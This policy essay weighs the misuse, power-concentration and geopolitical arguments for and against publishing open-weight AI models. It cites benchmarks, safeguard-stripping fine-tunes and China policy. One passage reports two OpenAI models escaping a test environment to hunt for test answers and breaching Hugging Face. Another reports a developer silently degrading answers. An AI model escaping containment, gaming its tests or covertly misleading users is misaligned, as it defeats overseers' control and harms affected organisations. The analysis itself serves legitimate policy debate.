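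Hadley's organisation tried to measure the difference. Its pilot benchmark graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed, to requests for help with terrorism. For comparison, the testers collected what a competent person would find through equivalent web searches in a similar time. About a third of the responses gave real help beyond the search results. On requests about chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public sources, and nine of those models gave accurate and usable instructions. The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on Hadley's list. Each test was a single question with no follow-up, so a persistent user would probably get more help.

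Open models did not do systematically worse than closed ones in this pilot. The two safest were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, which is open-weight. Changing only the stated purpose of a request from harm to research raised the share of requests that models complied with from 17% to 42%. If closed models comply this readily, publishing weights removes less protection than people who oppose release over misuse assume. But the developer of a closed model can fix a weakness after finding it, and two open-weight models with their safeguards removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests in the pilot.

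The choice of baseline also matters for hacking. In the tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 was a clear advance on GLM-5.2. It got six steps further on average through the simulated corporate attack and scored 32% against 24% on the browser flaws. It added nothing new compared with the best closed models, which were far ahead. However, the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public can only use those models with the safeguards on. An attacker choosing between K3 and a guarded closed model would therefore see a smaller gap than the testers measured.

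Hadley discusses a 2026 article by Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, who argue that AI makes terrorists more efficient but does not transform terrorism, and that terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Hadley agrees with nearly all of this but argues that a stripped open model on private hardware has those same qualities, and that nobody is monitoring it. This is only partly convincing for a model as large as K3, since few terrorists can afford the machines to run it. Hadley answers that someone could host a stripped version in a permissive country and sell access, which would also bypass the oversight that hosting companies might otherwise provide.

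New evidence has pushed estimates of biological risk both up and down. In the original survey, most experts did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model matched one by April 2025. The organisation Active Site then ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their predictions of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. They also predicted that the risk of an outbreak would double if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement. These forecasters evidently see knowledge as one obstacle among several. Someone who agrees with them would expect release to increase biological misuse less than the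 capability tests alone suggest.

### Defenders and the Hugging Face intrusion

Another reply is that defenders need strong models too, and that the safeguards on closed models can get in their way. This happened to Hugging Face itself in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent carried out from beginning to end. The agent got in through the company's system for processing datasets, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. To find out what it had done, the security team needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events.

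Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading models on their developers' commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, where AI agents did in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. None of the stolen credentials in the log left the company's systems. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack, but adds that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

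Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it when it wrote this. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the attack came from two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. They had escaped from a test environment and were looking for the answers to the tests that OpenAI staff were giving them. An open model helped with the defence against these closed models.

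Hugging Face did use an open model to defend itself, as reported, but GLM-5.2 only analysed the attack after the company's monitoring system had detected it. Hugging Face's business also depends on open models. Closed developers could solve the same problem by giving vetted security teams access with fewer restrictions. GLM-5.2 did the job despite being well behind the best closed models at hacking, so a person who wants to keep only the strongest models closed can accept this account without changing position.

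The case is also weak evidence about biology. A company under cyberattack can use a model to read its logs and repair its systems within hours, but nobody can immunize a population that way. Gopal and colleagues call biotechnology "offense-dominant", meaning that attacking is easier than defending. An author who thinks of misuse mainly as hacking might therefore expect release to help defenders as much as attackers, while one who thinks mainly of epidemics would not. Boaz Barak separates hacking from epidemics in much the same way.

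### Filtering the training data

If a model never learned how to help with a biological attack, an attacker couldn't recover that knowledge by removing its refusals, and developers could publish the model at much less risk. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained some on the full collection and others on a version with documents about biological threats filtered out. The filter first flagged documents containing suspicious terms. In one version of the pipeline, a small classifier then checked the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

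The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with public multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They removed questions that a model could answer by spotting patterns in the options. On a version of the test that hid the competing answers, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the team found no loss of ability in other subjects. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted this more than ten times better than models with the best existing protections. Harmless fine-tuning quickly weakened one of the rival protections but had no effect on the protection from filtering.

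O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their work. Their models were tiny by 2026 standards (K3 has about 400 times as many parameters), were not trained as chat assistants and trailed other open models of their own size. Answering questions about biology is also much less than helping someone in a laboratory. And 10,000 steps is not very many, because an attacker who can run a hundred can cheaply run thousands. The researchers think suitable text would be harder to obtain, since the question set and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, but they have not tested how much of it a real attacker would need.

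A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied the relevant scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding a second protection after training prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. The researchers argue that this matters less than it seems, because an attacker who can find the right documents could read them without a model. That is a fair point about finding information, but it is less persuasive if the model mainly helps by explaining the documents, as Gopal and colleagues fear.

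Filtering training data appears to remove specific knowledge but not a general willingness to do harm. When other teams filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. Casper and colleagues add that removing an entire field of science seems to work better than removing a narrow topic, and that one attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. Hacking knowledge is harder to filter because attackers need much of the same knowledge as defenders and ordinary programmers.

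How much risk filtering would have to remove depends on the author. In the worked example, the author who fears misuse most would accept a rise in misuse risk of at most about 3.3%, but the assumed rise is 40%. Filtering would have to remove more than nine-tenths of the added misuse risk to change that author's mind, if the model had no other benefits. Filtering might become good enough for someone worried almost entirely about epidemics, if the results hold for large models, but this looks unlikely for someone worried about cyberattacks.

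### Testing and conditional release

OpenAI ran the kind of test Hadley wants before it published gpt-oss. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes how the company delayed the release in July 2025, trained the model to perform malicious tasks, and concluded that the result was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. Hundreds of versions stripped of safeguards appeared after the release. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Özcan and colleagues object that each developer applied its own standard with no outside check. They want shared rules with stricter conditions for more capable models and eventually, for some high-risk purposes, weights that only verified users can obtain. They want this partly to protect openness, which they think a single serious misuse could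 end.

Concordia AI and Z.AI have worked out such conditions in more detail. They would judge an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do after modifying it, and they think an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. A model whose risks stay broadly acceptable even after hostile modification would get a full release. One with tolerable risks would get a staged or restricted release, and one that crosses a red line would stay unpublished until the developer has assessed it again. They also take society's resilience into account, so a model that is too dangerous to release this year might become acceptable once DNA suppliers screen their orders properly.

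Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the risk of misuse. Vetted security partners examined the model first, then Z.AI offered wider access through its own service, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Casper and colleagues also discuss staged methods, and Casper's talk mentions publishing most of a model while keeping some layers on the developer's servers. Staging gives developers time to notice problems and defenders time to prepare, but once the weights are published, the release is as irreversible as an immediate one.

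Casper spends much of the talk on misuse but still says it is hard to overstate the good that open weights do by spreading power and enabling safety research. The biosecurity explainer *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* likewise ends with a question about the conditions under which developers should publish weights. Ryan Greenblatt, who expects open weights to cause deaths, does not campaign against them.

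These authors differ little from outright opponents of release if capable models cannot pass the tests they propose. Hadley thinks that people can probably remove the safeguards of every open-weight model, and that no developer has convincingly shown otherwise. Hadley's test, if applied strictly to the most capable models, would therefore block most of their releases today, which is close to what Esvelt's group wanted in 2023.

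## Do authors who fear concentrated power most favour release?

Writers who worry about a few people controlling AI generally want open models to exist, and several give that worry as their reason, but they don't all want the same models published. Vitalik Buterin, who created Ethereum, has mainly defended models that run on ordinary computers, while the signatories of a July 2026 open letter oppose any ban on open weights. Buterin gives a probability of doom but none for concentrated power, and the letter contains no probabilities. Yann LeCun, who also supports release, thinks AI takeover is so unlikely that he could reach his position without fearing a monopoly.

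### Buterin's estimate and what it leaves out

In 2023 Buterin put the probability of a terrible outcome from AI, such as human extinction, at about 10%. In a 2024 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he lowered it to 8 or 9%, mainly because AI had improved less in the previous year than in the year before, which made disaster within five years seem less likely. That reason no longer holds. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, contrasts the chatbots of 2024 with the AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. In the same essay he sympathises with developers of open weights, so his support doesn't seem to depend on slow progress.

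The 8–9% also leaves out much of what Buterin fears. He told 80,000 Hours that he takes seriously both the idea that AI might kill everyone and the idea that it might create a totalitarian world government. He said that handing all power over AI to one organisation in response to the danger of extinction would create "the most powerful Big Brother from which there is no escape". He described how the Russian authorities let a protest happen, identify the participants with cameras and facial recognition, and arrest them at home days or months later.

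According to the website Erdscribe, Buterin's vision for AI in 2026 includes avoiding a permanent and inescapable loss of power to human institutions, "classic" superintelligence disasters, and chaos caused by attackers outpacing defenders. These closely match power concentration, AI takeover and misuse, but he lists them without ranking them. He adds a fourth danger that fits none of the three, a world in which AIs push humans into retirement. How he divides the risk is therefore unknown, and the claim that concentrated power worries him most is an inference from his emphasis.

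In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) describes online polls suggesting that many people fear concentrated power. He asked respondents to imagine a technology too dangerous for everyone to have, and to choose between giving somebody a monopoly over it and delaying it for ten years. A large majority chose the delay on all three platforms and for all three possible monopolists. The respondents were not a random sample, but their answers show that someone who fears a monopoly need not support release, and may prefer that nobody has the technology yet.

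### Would many rival AIs stay balanced?

Buterin sees advantages in central control, because a single controller could switch off a dangerous system and would not have to rush to beat rivals. The alternative, which he calls "polytheistic AI", would give every country, and perhaps every company and person, an AI of its own, so that no one could take over the world. Buterin thinks any political theory from before superintelligence would clearly favour many AIs over one. But he doubts the balance would last, because one AI could easily get far ahead of the others.

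His doubt depends on how AI improves. Suppose the leading AI has an ability of 1.2 on some scale and its nearest rival has 1. If both double every year, they reach 9.6 and 8 after three years, and the leader is still 20% ahead. Now suppose that better AI speeds up its own improvement, so that a system's growth rate is proportional to its ability. The rate is 50% a year at 1, 60% at 1.2 and 100% at 2. After one year the leader is at 3 and the rival at 2. Six months later they are at 12 and 4, so the leader's ability is three times its rival's. The numbers are invented, but they show why a small lead could matter. In Buterin's worst case, one developer finds a breakthrough, such as a way to multiply its computing power by a hundred, and uses it to find all the other improvements before anyone else.

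The pace of AI progress affects how much open weights can do. If AI improves at a steady exponential rate, people using a model four months behind the leader always stay the same multiple behind. If progress speeds up, the same four months could leave them far behind, and open weights would do little to restrain the leader.

### What Buterin wants people to publish

In the 2024 interview Buterin suggested that any regulation of AI should exempt models that run on realistic consumer hardware. He argued that open models give people privacy and independence only if they are small enough for people to run themselves, since hardly anyone can run or fine-tune a larger one. Kimi K3 would not qualify for the exemption, which would also become riskier with time because he expects even laptops to run superintelligence eventually.

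That same year Buterin posted on X that open models on consumer hardware are a hedge against a future in which a few people control the servers that mediate most human thought. He added that such models carry much less risk of doom than militaries or power-hungry corporations. Buterin thus explicitly bases his support for open models at least partly on his fear of concentrated power. His comparison of doom risks is less useful for decisions about release, because it compares small open models with the large systems of companies and armies, not with the same small models kept closed. Someone could accept his claim and still oppose publishing a frontier model.

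Buterin also believes that open models can make AI safer to use. Akolkar reports in *Vitalik Buterin Slams Agentic AI Models, Prefers Open-Weight AI Models Instead* that he criticised the industry's focus on autonomous agents and backed open-weight models that people can edit, arguing that human input makes results safer and better. But people can run an open model as an autonomous agent, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2, so publishing weights does not guarantee the human input he wants.

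Buterin's newest essay, from November 2026, deals more directly with frontier AI. It responds to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had defended a strategy called Plan C. In Buterin's summary, AI companies that care about alignment would race to widen their lead, pause together just before superintelligence became dangerous, make one AI as safe as they could, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. Buterin thinks this is in practice the same as openly nationalist plans to win the race, because both rely on the "good guys" getting there first. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he also argues that if several laboratories adopted Plan C, each might treat the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat.

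Buterin sympathises with open-weight laboratories because wider access would make countries and institutions less dependent on a few firms. He also expects public weights to reduce closed laboratories' advantage and make defensive tools more widely available, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). He has also suggested a "transparent sandbox", in which several jurisdictions would each physically hold part of a model's weights so that no organisation could easily control the whole set. This alternative to release would limit concentration without letting the public download the model.

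His wider programme, d/acc (the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration), favours technologies that help people defend themselves. Bitcoinist quotes his prediction of a near future in which a disease five times worse than Covid "turns out to be a non-issue", thanks to tools like open-source air monitoring and instantly updated vaccine code. If he is right, releasing model weights would add less to the risk of an epidemic. Also in early 2025, he considered a temporary worldwide cut in AI computing power as a fallback if milder rules failed, so he does not oppose every form of control.

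Buterin himself connects people's expectations of AI with their attitudes to sharing it. He writes that those who expect a technological revolution as big as the industrial one will naturally want all of humanity to share it, while those who think superintelligence could be able to destroy the world in under three years will be horrified that companies are building it at full speed. He also asks how he would approach safety if he were more "ASI-pilled" (convinced that artificial superintelligence is coming) and more opposed to open weights, so he evidently thinks those two attitudes often go together.

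Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, put the total risk at around 10%, almost the same as Buterin did. He ranked rogue AI first, with totalitarianism and dangerous centralisation not far behind, and was somewhat more sympathetic than Buterin to accepting centralised control as the lesser evil. Wiblin was discussing control of AI in general, not the publication of weights, and he suspected that trust in authority explains much of the disagreement. Even so, the two differ in the direction that their emphasis on different risks would predict.

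### LeCun, Howard and Konwinski

Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when the company published its Llama models. He has put the probability of an AI catastrophe below 0.01%, less than the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity. In 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI, an outcome he called a catastrophe. These two statements are consistent only if his 0.01% estimate excludes concentrated power.

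LeCun's low estimate of the risk could explain his support for release even if he didn't fear monopoly. If release doubled a 0.01% risk, it would add one chance in ten thousand, and almost any benefit from open models would outweigh that. So although he cites concentrated power as a reason for release, his case doesn't show that fear of it leads people to support release.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing and surveillance of AI development would probably fail and could concentrate power badly enough to undo gains made since the Enlightenment. He wanted governments to regulate what people do with models instead of who may build them. His argument does not depend on AI takeover being very unlikely. More capable AI strengthens it, because the few people with access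 would have a greater advantage over everyone else, but also makes misuse worse. Howard's conclusion therefore depends on his belief that a society with wide access to AI could defend itself.

Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, calls the distribution of AI's power "just as important" as misuse, and doesn't treat takeover as a separate risk. The essay discusses a June 2026 policy under which Anthropic silently gave worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Konwinski objects less to the policy, which Anthropic reversed after criticism, than to the company's assumption that the decision was its to make.

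Konwinski proposes a research commons, "not openness at all costs". This would be a shared institution where university and industry scientists could work at the frontier without joining a private laboratory. It would need access to the best models, public and philanthropic money, and computing power on the scale that frontier companies use, though Konwinski concedes that it still could not match their budgets. The essay sets no rule for when developers should publish weights, so anyone who cites Konwinski in favour of releasing a particular model is making an inference.

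*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Stimson Center, warns against concentrated power and doubts that restrictions work. It predicts that an open model will match the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos within a year. It argues that restricting access would therefore gain little time while giving control to a few companies and American agencies, and could draw money away from repairing vulnerable software. The article concedes that temporary restrictions may have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind. Someone who shared the article's fear of concentrated power but expected restrictions to hold for ten years could reject its conclusion.

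### The July 2026 letter

The largest public statement for open weights came from industry. The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* first appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face and Mistral (NVIDIA, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising it and reads it as an attempt to prevent American restrictions on open models. By 3 August, according to Microsoft's later copy (2026), the letter had more than 270 signatories. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX had joined, but Anthropic had not.

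The signatories argue that keeping a model closed doesn't make it safe, since attackers can breach it, users can misuse it, and it can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. If society depends on a few closed models, a failure in one affects everyone who relies on it. With open weights, many researchers can look for flaws, and customers can avoid being locked into one provider. They admit that developers lose control of published weights, but reply that defenders need AI as capable as the attackers'.

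An example from six weeks earlier supports part of this. According to the Stimson Center, Amazon warned the White House on 12 June about a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5. The government responded by barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos, and the rule was so complicated to follow that Anthropic withdrew both products. One government order had cut off every customer at once, whereas people with an open model on their own machines would have kept it.

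But open weights can create a single point of failure too. If thousands of companies build on the same downloaded model, they all inherit any hidden flaw, and the developer cannot correct their copies. Users are better protected when they can switch quickly between several different models. The letter's signatories do want a wide choice of models, but publishing weights doesn't by itself prevent everyone from choosing the same one. Buterin (2026) raises a related concern in *AI With Us, Not Without Us* about giant data centres that are copies of one another.

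The letter doesn't rank AI risks or give their probabilities, and it doesn't mention AI takeover or biological weapons. It mostly describes concentration as a commercial problem of high prices, weak competition and dependence on a few suppliers, which is much milder than the totalitarian government that Buterin fears. The more than 270 organisations that signed probably hold many different views of catastrophe, and many of them would profit from open models. Signing doesn't commit a company to publishing its own best models, and OpenAI signed while keeping its strongest models closed.

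### How open weights could weaken a monopoly

The simplest check on a supplier's power is that customers can leave. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes open weights as the only way an AI can truly be the user's property. Customers can benefit from open models without switching to them, because the supplier knows that a steep price rise or an unwelcome rule might drive customers away.

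Most large American companies have stayed with the leading suppliers. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) reports that three providers handle about 88% of the AI requests that US enterprises' live systems send through providers' APIs. The article's author, who works for Reflection, a signatory of the July letter, uses the figure to argue for more open models, but it could equally suggest that open models have so far done little to weaken the leaders' position. The figure excludes models that companies run on their own machines, so it probably understates the use of open weights. It also doesn't show whether the three providers treat their customers better because open models exist.

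Prices are clearer evidence of competition. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on a general index and cost 60% as much. Another comparison put an open model two points behind Claude Fable 5 at 30% of the price. Closed developers can therefore charge a premium mainly for work that open models cannot yet do. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, signed the July letter.

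Independent scrutiny of published models is the other check, though none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined included the training data details required by the strict definition of open source. Researchers can also examine only the models that companies publish. An executive who had secretly trained a model to serve only themselves would probably not release it, and scrutiny of other companies' models would not expose the plot.

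### Why a monopoly could survive open weights

The strongest models remain closed. Mozilla reports that on 1 September closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis index and open models held the next four. A company that wants help with its accounts loses little by using a model a few months old, but in a cyberattack or a race to automate research, being slightly better than the opponent can decide the outcome. Open weights may therefore prevent a monopoly over ordinary business software and still leave one developer with a decisive strategic advantage.

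Mozilla also used data on the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Open models reached a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could. Open models' task length was doubling faster, every 3.9 months, and they would catch up in about eleven months if both trends continued. That would be the opposite of Buterin's scenario, in which the leader pulls away. But a small change in either trend would alter the result, and such comparisons leave out models that companies keep private.

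Even if everyone had the best weights, computing power would still be concentrated, as Bostrom and Barak both warn. A company that can run 100,000 copies of a model can do 10,000 times as much work with it as a university that can run ten. Konwinski's commons and the letter's request for wider access to computing power both address this problem. Buterin's exemption for consumer hardware avoids the problem for small models, but those models are less likely to restrain a government or a frontier company.

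Developers can also stop releasing open models. Mozilla's index includes models whose weights companies had promised but not yet published, and Buterin points out that OpenAI began as an open alternative to Google before becoming closed. Models that are already published remain available, but they fall behind. If open releases stopped for a year and closed models kept improving at the pace Mozilla measured, closed models would go from handling tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can to nearly eight times as long. Users could still leave their supplier, but only for much worse models.

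Publishing weights might help a government concentrate power. The Stimson Center mentions a public clash over military use of Anthropic's Claude, in which the company's control over its model gave it some ability to object. A developer loses that ability once officials have downloaded a model and run it on their own machines. Facial recognition like that Buterin describes in Russia doesn't need a frontier model. Open weights would give useful tools to both protesters and the police.

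An author can accept all this and still favour release, because open weights only have to reduce the danger somewhat. In the worked example, the author who fears concentration most assigns it 12 points of risk, and release adds 0.8 points of misuse risk. Release therefore lowers this author's total if it cuts concentration risk by more than about 6.7%. But if half of the 12 points come from companies and half from governments, and release cuts the corporate risk by 20% while raising the government risk by 10%, concentration risk falls by only 0.6 points. The total then rises by 0.2 points, and this author narrowly opposes release.

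## What if the power an author fears is a foreign government?

Fear of concentrated power is a reason to favour release only if release weakens the power the author fears. Publishing weights may weaken an AI company, because its customers gain an alternative. It does much less to a foreign government that can train its own models. In the worked example, the author who fears concentration most assigns it 12 points of risk. Suppose ten of those points come from such a government and two from companies. If release cuts the corporate risk by 20% and leaves the foreign risk unchanged, it removes 0.4 points and adds 0.8 points of misuse risk. Total risk rises by 0.4 points, so this author opposes release unless it also cuts the foreign risk by more than 4%.

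### Amodei's ranking and policies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears a foreign government most. On 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Anthropic published a statement in which he ranked his fears and named a policy for each. He was responding to reports that US officials might ban Chinese open-weight models and to critics who, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, thought Anthropic wanted a ban to protect its business.

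Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has. It could use that AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people more deeply than any government can now. His secondary concern combines misuse, through cyberattacks or biological attacks, with serious alignment problems. In the statement, he gives no probabilities and does not say whether misuse or misalignment worries him more.

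Amodei considers open weights irrelevant to the primary concern. He writes that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. He therefore wants the United States to limit what China can train by refusing to sell it powerful chips and chipmaking equipment and by stopping others from smuggling them in. China makes few advanced chips itself, and a model's abilities grow with the computing power used to train it, so Amodei thinks China cannot overtake the United States without American chips.

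Amodei also wants action against industrial-scale distillation, which takes much less computing power than training from scratch and so partly defeats the chip controls. He thinks it can bring China to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. Many of the companies that do this publish their weights, but he objects to the copying and to the state behind it, not to the publication.

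Open weights matter to the secondary concern. Amodei writes that they potentially carry more risk than closed models, for the reasons that opponents of release usually give. But he thinks that banning American businesses from using them would not reduce that risk, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants governments to require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He considers open models without dangerous abilities a public good.

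Amodei himself connects each fear to a policy, so his position follows from how he ranks them. The ranking explains why he puts chips first, but not why he rejects a ban. Someone who feared misuse most could reject a ban for the same reason he does, that it would miss the attackers.

### The January essay

Amodei had already written in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that people should probably worry substantially more about powerful actors using AI to seize power than about small groups using it to destroy. He listed the actors he feared in order of severity: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. Open weights most directly restrain AI companies, so releasing them would do little about the actors he fears most. Amodei did not draw this conclusion in January, because the essay never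 mentions open models.

One critic argued a month later that this omission undermined most of the defences in the essay. On biological weapons the criticism is largely right. Amodei relied first on training models to refuse and on classifiers that block dangerous answers. Anyone who downloads a model can remove the refusal training and run the model without the classifiers. His other defences, such as screening DNA orders and developing vaccines faster, would still work, but they are not yet strong. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He calls screening a complement to safeguards on AI, not a substitute.

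The July statement fills part of this gap. Amodei argues that, besides testing, chip controls help indirectly against misuse, because they make it harder to train powerful models beyond the reach of American law. Chip controls could also help with misalignment. The January essay describes them as a way to gain a few years in which democracies could build AI more carefully and still stay ahead. Amodei expects them to gain no more than a few years, because China will eventually make its own chips.

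The critic also pointed out that authoritarian governments already use open models for surveillance. Amodei fears much stronger AI, but the point weakens his claim that release is irrelevant to authoritarian power. China's government can probably get what it needs from companies under its own jurisdiction, whether or not they publish anything, but a smaller dictatorship with data centres and no AI developer cannot. Amodei worried in January that such governments might seize foreign-owned data centres on their territory and use the AI inside them. If the best weights were public, these governments would not need to steal a model. Amodei considers this danger much smaller than the one from China, but an author who considered it the larger one would have a reason to oppose release that he lacks.

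Earlier fears of China were mainly about theft. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that American laboratories were doing far too little to stop China from stealing their weights and research secrets. A laboratory cannot publish weights that it must keep from spies, so his argument about theft implies that the most advanced American weights should stay closed, though this is an inference. By 2026 the strongest open weights were Chinese, and American officials were accusing Chinese companies of copying closed models through distillation, which requires only a model's outputs and so works even if the weights are secret.

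### Testing and the dispute about defenders

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) described how mandatory testing might work, again without mentioning open models. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If the results were unacceptable, the government could block or reverse the release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

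Only half of that power works on an open model, because nobody can reverse the publication of weights. Regulators would have to find the problem before release and test what the model can do after someone has stripped its safeguards. The June proposal would also require developers of advanced models to protect their weights with strong security. Read literally, this would forbid publishing them, but the July statement implies that open models could pass the tests and be released. Amodei says there that testing should settle whether open models are more dangerous, and that nobody should assume the answer. If capable open models usually fail the tests, his policy would keep many of them unpublished, though he opposes banning them as a category.

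Amodei acknowledges that testing would also have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He is generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI but thinks biological weapons may be an exception, since dictatorships do not want terrorist epidemics either. Unless China agrees, American tests could keep a model like K3 out of American businesses but could not stop Moonshot from publishing it. His policy against misuse is therefore weakest against the developers who publish the strongest open weights.

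Amodei agrees with much of the industry letter that Microsoft and others signed, including its claims that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He disagrees that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending a population would take years even in the best case.

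The letter's argument about defenders concerns cyberattacks, where the two sides are closer. In January Amodei saw some hope that cyber defence could keep up with attack, given enough investment. But he made an exception for a country with the world's most powerful AI, because others could not defend themselves against it even if the technology otherwise favoured neither attack nor defence. On that view, giving everyone the second-best model would help against criminals but not against the government he fears most.

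### Restricting Chinese models

Other people who fear China want to restrict its open models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four measures that US officials considered in 2025:

- adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence;
- an official warning about threats from Chinese laboratories;
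- an executive order allowing US companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches;
- supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. Kimi K3 revived the idea, but the administration was also defending open weights. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation but condemned covert distillation on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over covert distillation. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the White House's framework for cooperating with developers before release explicitly does not restrict open models once they are public. Officials were separately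 negotiating limits on the use of Chinese models.

In November the administration was considering a milder measure that would make companies publicly disclose which Chinese models they use. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb replied that it uses only a few Chinese models and runs them through American providers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the disclosure idea and said that risks remain even when companies run the models on their own infrastructure.

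Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wants to go much further. In an interview with Froman (2026), *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, he proposed that the government bar American businesses from dealing with Chinese AI companies, bar American cloud providers from hosting Chinese models, and use export controls to stop anyone from running those models on American chips. The rules would cover both open and closed Chinese models but exempt American open-weight models. McGuire objects to where a model comes from. He does not expect an American ban on frontier open models within a year.

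Amodei and McGuire both want to deny China computing power, and neither opposes open weights as such. They disagree about whether it matters that American businesses use Chinese models. Amodei calls this irrelevant to his primary concern, which is what China's government can do with its own AI. McGuire worries that Chinese models will write more and more of the software that American businesses run on, and cites evidence that these models are more likely to insert vulnerabilities when the user appears to be a US government employee.

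*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 Just Security article by McGuire, a former State Department official, cites research by the security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike found that prompts on topics sensitive to the Chinese government made DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws. This could be an accidental effect of political training rather than sabotage, but customers would inherit the flaws either way. Running the model on American hardware keeps data from flowing to China but does not remove the flaws. McGuire adds that fine-tuning might remove them, but nobody could confirm it by inspecting the weights.

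Chinese models could also strengthen China commercially. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares them with Huawei's telecoms business, arguing that China gives the weights away, sells products and services around them, and so makes customers dependent on it. K3's licence gives this argument some support. According to Just Security, a company that sells access to hosted models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. But Moonshot cannot switch off a copy that a customer already has, so the customer depends on Moonshot mainly for later versions. McGuire, by contrast, sees China becoming more dependent on American technology, because K3 needs advanced chips that come almost entirely from American firms.

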